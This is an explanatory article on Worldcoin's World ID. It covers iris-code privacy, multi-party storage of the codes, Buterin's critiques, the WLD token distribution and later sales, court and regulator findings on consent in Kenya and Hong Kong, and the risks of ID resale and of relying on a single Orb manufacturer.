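At launch, Buterin distinguished the anonymity of using World ID from the privacy of the stored iris codes, which he thought leaked only a little information. Someone who scans a person's iris, by force or in secret, can compute the code and check the database to find out whether that person has joined. They can't see what the person has done with World ID, because the private key isn't generated from the iris. The codes might also reveal sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions, but Buterin judged this to be far less than street cameras collect and found the privacy of the stored codes sufficient.

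The cryptographer Matthew Green was more suspicious. In a blog post, *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, he described searching the project's documents and some of its code for an obvious flaw. He began fully convinced that Worldcoin was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database for online commerce, and ended about 40 per cent confident of it. He was pleasantly surprised by how carefully the designers had separated transactions from the identity database. He still wouldn't scan his own eyes, but admitted, "I can't quite tell you how it would hurt."

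Green worries most about how the data might be used later. Worldcoin currently uses the iris only to detect duplicates, so a thief who copies an iris code can't spend anyone's money with it. But people constantly lose the keys to their cryptocurrency, and a project with a billion users would be under pressure to let them recover their funds with an eye scan, which would make iris data worth stealing. Green also imagines a credit business for people without official ID, though he notes that a company with this aim could have started there without first building so much privacy technology.

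He also found some weaknesses in the present design. The company stored each iris code next to the matching public key, and may have linked some codes to phone numbers and email addresses that users chose to give. Timing could also expose people, because if one public key joins the list and one wallet claims its first tokens minutes later, an observer can guess that they belong together.

The photographs that some users let the project keep are more sensitive than the codes. The project kept them so that engineers who improve the algorithm can compute new codes from the old images, without people having to return to an Orb. Green disliked this because the project presumably held the key to the encrypted images. The whitepaper also describes a way to upgrade the algorithm without the images. The system can keep the old codes, compute both an old-style and a new-style code for each newcomer,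 and compare each with the stored codes of the same type. The old images are necessary only if the old codes are so inaccurate that the project has to replace them. The contributors expected to move the images to users' phones in late 2023 and then probably end central storage.

### Splitting the codes among three parties

Buterin had suggested storing the codes in a multi-party computation system for anyone who wanted more privacy than the launch design offered. Bloemen and four colleagues worked out how to do this fast enough for the system that the Foundation planned to deploy in 2024. Two of the five worked for the Foundation, which also paid for part of the research. All five took the risks of a central database more seriously than Buterin had, warning that its owner could discriminate against ethnic groups and that it would be a prime target for thieves.

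In a simplified version of the splitting, the Orb picks a random straight line for each secret value. The line's height at zero is the secret, and the Orb gives each of three parties the line's height at a different point. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, so no party learns anything from its own share, but any two shares determine the line and therefore reveal the secret.

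The parties can compare codes without putting them back together. They represent a 0 bit as +1, a 1 bit as −1 and a masked bit as 0. Multiplying two codes position by position and adding the results gives the number of bits that agree minus the number that differ. With 10,000 usable bits, a stranger scores around 1,000 and a returning member around 6,000. Each party does the multiplication on its own shares, and the three then exchange randomised messages to check whether any score is above the threshold. The protocol can combine all the answers into a single yes or no.

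The method needs expensive hardware but is fast enough. With eight high-end graphics processors for each party, the researchers checked 32 people against a database of 4.2 million iris codes in under two seconds. At that speed, checking one new person against a billion codes would take about 14 seconds, so a worldwide system would need many more machines.

A thief who breaks into one party's machines now gets only meaningless numbers, and no single employee or company can read the codes. But any two of the parties can pool their shares and rebuild the database. The protocol also assumes that all three follow the rules, although the researchers say they can adapt it to withstand parties that cheat. The planned deployment put all three on machines rented from Amazon, probably in the same data centre. The protection therefore depends on whether organisations independent of one another control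 those machines, which the mathematics can't guarantee.

Splitting the codes also doesn't stop someone with access to the check from learning whether a person has joined, because the system has to reveal this to work. It doesn't protect any photographs that users have let the project keep, either.

### One person, one identity

In 2025, two years after launch, Buterin raised a different objection in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" is short for zero-knowledge). He argued that a system that gives each person exactly one identity could leave people with less privacy than they have today, even if the cryptography works perfectly. Buterin applies the argument equally to passport-based schemes, although Biometric Update presented the essay as partly an attack on World.

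People who want to speak under a pseudonym usually need a second account. An ordinary person can now open about five Google accounts without much trouble. A social network that requires World ID could limit each person to one account, and Buterin expects many would, because that suits their business. A teacher who posts under her own name then couldn't write anonymously about her school on that network, even though the zero-knowledge proof would still hide her account from other websites.

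The other danger is that a government or employer can force someone to hand over their private key and use it to compute their nullifier for every site, which exposes all their accounts at once. The United States was already requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Buterin describes a partial defence in which the user and the website compute the nullifier together, so that the user can't reveal it alone, but this requires every website to keep a service running.

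World ID would let a forum apply a milder rule by offering each person five contexts, and so five accounts that nobody could link through the proofs. Buterin thinks a known limit would still be risky, since someone who can demand one identity can demand all five. He would prefer each extra identity to be harder to get than the last, with *N* identities costing *N*². He reasons that someone with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and ten times as much at stake, and so gains a hundred times as much from voting. Two accounts would then cost four units, which an ordinary person could afford, while a thousand would cost a million.

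No existing system works exactly this way. Buterin thinks the closest practical equivalent is a world with many kinds of ID, where most people have several and nobody can be sure how many. Websites would accept more than one kind, so someone with damaged eyes could use a passport instead. He thinks the greatest risk is that nearly everyone adopts a single system, allowing websites to make it the only way to log in. World ID is nowhere near that point, but the whitepaper aimed to create a credential for everyone.

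## The token, the app and control of the network

Few websites will accept World ID until many people hold one, which gives people little reason to join early. The whitepaper's solution is to give early joiners WLD as a reason to visit an Orb. In July 2023 a verified user could claim 25 WLD in World App and expect further grants. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups* reported that people who hadn't yet visited an Orb could reserve tokens.

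### Who gets the ten billion tokens

The launch rules cap the supply at 10 billion WLD for 15 years, after which the network's governance can allow inflation of up to 1.5 per cent. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) gives the launch split, which a Worldcoin representative confirmed:

| Recipient | Share | WLD |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 75% | 7.5 billion |
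| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 13.5% | 1.35 billion |
| Initial development team | 9.8% | 980 million |
| Reserve | 1.7% | 170 million |

In a December 2022 presentation for investors, the share of tokens reserved for the team and its backers was 20 per cent. The project later raised it to 25 per cent, citing a difficult market and a launch more "complex and costly" than expected. Investors and team members could not sell their tokens in the first year, and the tokens would unlock gradually over the following two.

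The Foundation aimed to give users 6 billion of the community's 7.5 billion tokens. An equal split among eight billion people would give each person three quarters of a token. If every newcomer received the 25 WLD on offer at launch, the 6 billion would run out after 240 million people, or 3 per cent of humanity. So the project can't use the same tokens both to reward early joiners generously and to give everyone in the world an equal share.

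Of the 100.7 million WLD in circulation on launch day, 100 million were on loan to market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell a token so that other people can trade it. Users held only the other 0.7 million, which they had moved over from the test phase, and about 42 million more were reserved for people who had already joined. Critics quoted by DL News argued that the launch favoured the trading firms over ordinary buyers. The loans were due to end after three months, and without market makers users would have struggled to sell their grants. But the launch price came from trading in about 1 per cent of the eventual supply, so it was a poor guide to what the rest would be worth.

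The whitepaper's section on the token's terms was blocked for many people. CoinDesk's reporters in Greece, India, Italy and the United Kingdom could not open it, and Weiss (2023) reports in *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap* having to use a virtual private network to open it from the United States.

### Selling tokens to pay the bills

The Foundation has since raised money by selling WLD to investors. In May 2025 its subsidiary World Assets sold 117 million tokens for $135 million, or about $1.15 each, to early backers including the venture capital firm a16z, as FXStreet's *WLD rallies as Worldcoin Foundation raises $135 million for network expansion* (2025) reported. Ten months later it began a sale of about 239 million tokens for $65 million, or about $0.27 each, to four buyers it did not name, according to TokenPost's *World Foundation Raises $65M in WLD Token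 OTC Sales*.

A third sale followed on 24 July 2026, exactly three years after the launch. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) names Pantera Capital as the lead investor. The other buyers included Bain Capital Crypto, Susquehanna Crypto and Eightco, a listed company that holds WLD as a treasury asset. None of the buyers may resell their tokens for a year. The Foundation called this a "first close" and would not say whether more sales were planned. WLD was trading at about $0.37, down from $2.76 on launch day, so the value of a 25 WLD grant had fallen from $69 to about $9.

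The Foundation stated that the tokens it sold "do not represent investment interest or rights to profits or returns". A spokesperson added that buyers get no stake in Tools for Humanity, the company that makes the Orb. Users receive the same token, so they get no stake either. The launch promise of a network "owned by everyone" is therefore fairly limited. Everyone could hold some of the currency and might one day vote on the rules, but the company's profits belong to its shareholders.

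### Why the grants are not a basic income

Weiss described the recurring grants as a universal basic income, but the Worldcoin Whitepaper acknowledges in its limitations section that a basic income would need funding from outside the project, such as a share of an AI lab's profits.

At the July 2026 price, all ten billion WLD tokens together were worth $3.7 billion, less than 50 cents for each person alive. Paying eight billion people one dollar a day would cost $2.9 trillion a year. Issuing more tokens wouldn't close the gap, because no income backs the token and recipients can only spend what someone else will pay for it. The value of a WLD grant also changes from day to day, so recipients can't plan around it.

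Buterin sees a different use for the grants, which give people an easily understood reason to learn about the system and a reason to come back and reclaim an identity they have sold. But a payment large enough to bring people to an Orb may also affect whether they agree freely to the scan.

### Consent to a paid scan

On launch day EPIC (2023), an American privacy group, accused the project of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to hand over biometrics they can never change. Payment alone doesn't make consent worthless, since people are paid to donate blood plasma and take part in drug trials. It matters whether people understand what they are giving up and can afford to refuse. Authorities in Kenya and Hong Kong found failures of both kinds.

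Kenya's data protection commissioner began asking questions in 2022 and told the company that June to restrict its data processing. In September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would continue. After the launch the commissioner cancelled the company's registration and, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found two Tools for Humanity companies liable for breaching the right to privacy. Five legal and human rights organisations took the matter to court. They argued that the company had bought people's consent with tokens worth about $50, and that anyone who refused would not receive them.

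Justice Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled largely in the challengers' favour on 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The companies had argued that participation was voluntary and informed, that they had submitted an assessment of the privacy risks, and that the Orb needed no equipment licence. The judge rejected all three points, finding that consent was not free, specific or informed and that the project was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens".

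The judge's reasoning about money is the weaker part of the ruling. The judge notes that people might feel pressure and concludes that they did not consent freely, which would seem to rule out almost any payment to a poor person. The evidence about how the scans took place is more damaging. Local operators often installed the app and accepted its terms for users, and someone who never saw the terms hasn't agreed to them, whether or not they were paid.

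The court ordered the companies to destroy the Kenyan biometric data within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision. It also prohibited them from collecting more without a proper risk assessment or with consent induced by WLD. The project could in principle scan Kenyans again if it registered, assessed the risks and stopped paying people to be scanned. It had already scanned people in New York without giving them tokens, so payment is a way to recruit people and isn't technically necessary.

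Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, made ten covert visits to six scanning sites before entering them with warrants in January 2024. *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024), dated 22 May, sets out the results. The project had scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong. The privacy notice and the biometric consent form were not available in Chinese, operators didn't explain them or answer questions, and nobody checked that participants were adults. The PCPD concluded that people could not give "real consent". It also objected to keeping images for up to ten years to train AI models, and to the lack of any way to report a false match, which the consent form warned might occur.

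The finding by the regulator, the PCPD, that the scans were unnecessary is less convincing. The operator beside the Orb could already see that a participant was human, as the PCPD reasoned, but the iris scan exists to detect people who have already joined. The PCPD referred to less intrusive ways to verify identity but did not address how to stop someone from joining twice.

The project had produced a Chinese privacy notice by the time of the decision, but the PCPD did not accept it as proof of compliance. The PCPD ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to stop all scanning in Hong Kong, and Digital Policy Alert's *PCPD investigation into Worldcoin project* lists the order as in force. The Block reported that by July 2026 authorities in other places, including Spain, Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea and the Philippines, had investigated, restricted, suspended or fined parts of the project. World's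 general reply is that it continues to engage with regulators.

### Selling a World ID

The Worldcoin Whitepaper requires a credential to be person-bound, but the system launched in 2023 did not meet this requirement. World ID accepted anyone who had the private key, and the whitepaper acknowledges that anyone who buys a key can use it.

A member could sell a World ID by handing over the key after signing up. Or, as Buterin explains, the seller could stand in front of the Orb and hold up a QR code from the buyer's phone, so that the buyer controlled the ID from the start. Blockworks' *Worldcoin isn’t as bad as it sounds*, an opinion piece, put the black-market price at as little as $30. A buyer who paid that and collected the 25 WLD grant on launch day would have more than recovered the money, so the grant meant to attract real people could also fund fraud.

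The older text kept by WorldDAO describes three remedies, none of them ready at launch. The project has since released all three.

For the face check, the Orb sends an encrypted, signed template of the person's face to their phone, which later compares it with a selfie. Someone who has bought another person's World ID fails because their face doesn't match. However, the phone's owner might tamper with the software or feed it a false camera image, so the Worldcoin Whitepaper recommends this check only where little is at stake. The check also depends on collecting face images, which Hong Kong's regulator considered excessive.

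A World ID holder can return to an Orb and scan their irises again to prove that the ID is theirs. The Worldcoin Whitepaper compares this to going to a notary, because it is more secure than a selfie but too inconvenient for everyday use.

Anyone who has lost or sold a World ID can visit an Orb and get a new one, which cancels the old one. Buterin considers this a good deterrent to sales, because a buyer can't trust a seller who can later cancel the ID. But it only works if sellers know they can do this and can get to an Orb. An order like Hong Kong's, meant to protect people from scanning, also prevents existing users from replacing their IDs unless they travel.

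Reissuing a World ID can let someone use a service twice, because nullifiers depend on the user's private key and a new key produces new nullifiers. If Ana votes in the town's poll, has her World ID reissued and votes again, the town sees two unrelated voters. The Worldcoin Whitepaper proposes admitting only people whose latest reissue came before voting opened. That protects a poll with a fixed start date, but not a shop that wants to give each person one free sample ever, and the whitepaper accepts that such uses will be limited.

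### Renting and coercion

A person who rents out a World ID for an afternoon has no reason to cancel it. Buterin thinks this does little harm when the renter only collects a day's grant, which is worth no more than the rent. It is serious in elections, because it lets people sell their votes. Some voting systems allow a voter to secretly replace an earlier vote, so a briber can never be sure of getting the vote they paid for. This protection fails if the briber has controlled the key since registration. Buterin suggests having four randomly chosen local people take part in each registration to make sure the newcomer leaves with their own key.

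None of the three remedies can detect whether the right person is acting willingly. Someone under threat can still take a selfie or look into an Orb. A buyer could threaten to hurt the seller if the World ID ever stops working. A government could scan everyone at the border with its own QR code, then ban independent Orbs so that nobody could undo it. Buterin suggests having people speak a set phrase when they register, which makes secret scanning harder, and cancelling IDs from devices used for mass coercion. He expects such measures to make abuse more visible and harder to carry out, but doubts that they can stop a truly hostile state. The Worldcoin Whitepaper likewise concedes that its defences can't fully prevent collusion or bribery.

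### One Orb maker and one main app

In December 2023 Tools for Humanity was still the only manufacturer of Orbs, as Fortune (2023) reported, and each one cost thousands of dollars to produce. The company had hired the contract manufacturer Jabil to increase production, but this didn't make the supply independent, because Jabil built Orbs to the company's orders. Tools for Humanity had published hardware designs under a licence that, according to Buterin, would not become properly open source for four years.

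The same company ran World App, and when the app was "at capacity" on launch day, users had no other app to use. This concentration also weakens one of the proposed safeguards. WorldDAO's *Hardware*, an older copy of the whitepaper's chapter on decentralising the Orb, describes a test in which the app sends the Orb a random challenge and checks the signature on its reply. The test would expose a counterfeit Orb, but it would not protect against a dishonest company that writes the software for both the app and the Orb, so it needs apps from independent developers to be of much value.

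The Foundation held the remaining powers. It governed the community's tokens, approved the Orbs that could issue World IDs, and could refuse to recognise IDs from a particular device or maker.

### Buterin's objection about manufacturers

Buterin warned that a single malicious or hacked manufacturer could create an unlimited number of identities. The server accepts any iris code with a valid signature from an approved Orb, so an attacker who controls an Orb's signing key can generate codes with a program instead of scanning eyes. These codes would easily pass the duplicate check, since a random string of bits looks like an iris that hasn't been registered.

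More manufacturers would make the network less dependent on Tools for Humanity, but they would also give attackers more targets. If each maker independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance of at least one bad maker among ten would be about 40 per cent. The Worldcoin Whitepaper adds that competing makers would be tempted to save money on cameras and security. It therefore calls for every factory to build to the same standard design, at least at first.

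They have several replies to the objection, and some of the wording is almost identical to Buterin's:

- A public registry lists the approved Orbs. Auditors visit the stated locations to check that each Orb exists and holds the right key, and could compare the number of people scanned with the number of World IDs issued.
- Each World ID carries a private record of the Orb that issued it. If an Orb turns out to be fraudulent, the Foundation can cancel its IDs, and any real people among the holders can verify again elsewhere.
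- Makers and operators could put down a deposit, which they would lose if auditors caught them cheating.
- The project could offer randomly chosen members a reward for verifying at a second Orb. Suppose 30 per cent normally accept. If only 15 per cent of one Orb's members do, perhaps half of them don't exist.

Together these measures make a large, lasting fraud difficult, but they work after the event. A thousand invented voters could decide a poll before an auditor noticed, and cancelling their IDs would not change the result unless the organisers ran the vote again. The body that cancels fake IDs also has considerable power, because it can cancel those of real people. The contributors leave other developers free to keep their own lists, and name splitting off a rival version of the protocol as a last resort.

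The Worldcoin Whitepaper concedes that nobody can eliminate trust in the hardware. A maker could skip part of the secure set-up, a chip supplier could leave a back door, or the Foundation could approve malicious software. When the chapter was written, Tools for Humanity could also log in to Orbs remotely to repair them.

### How far control had spread by late 2026

*Hardware* sets out milestones. Some were already in place when the contributors wrote it: a secure process for installing keys, outside audits, a private reward scheme for finding security flaws, and published designs for the less sensitive parts. The remaining milestones included a second distributor, a second manufacturer, and published figures for each Orb's location and number of scans. The hardest was a way for the public to check what software an Orb is running, which the contributors classed as research.

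The clearest progress since then has been in software. The Foundation has split the iris codes among several parties and open-sourced the code that does this. World ID 4.0 lets outside developers create additional credentials. A separate World ID app has been available since October 2026, though it also comes from the project.

Manufacture and governance have changed less. In July 2026, The Block still described Tools for Humanity as the company behind the project's hardware and software, and the Foundation as the body overseeing governance, grants and network operations. In its announcement of the token sale, summarised in PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026), the Foundation said it aims to achieve an open, decentralised protocol and to fund itself through application fees. Until those fees arrive, the network depends on investors' money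 and on sales of the token, which it promised to share with everyone.
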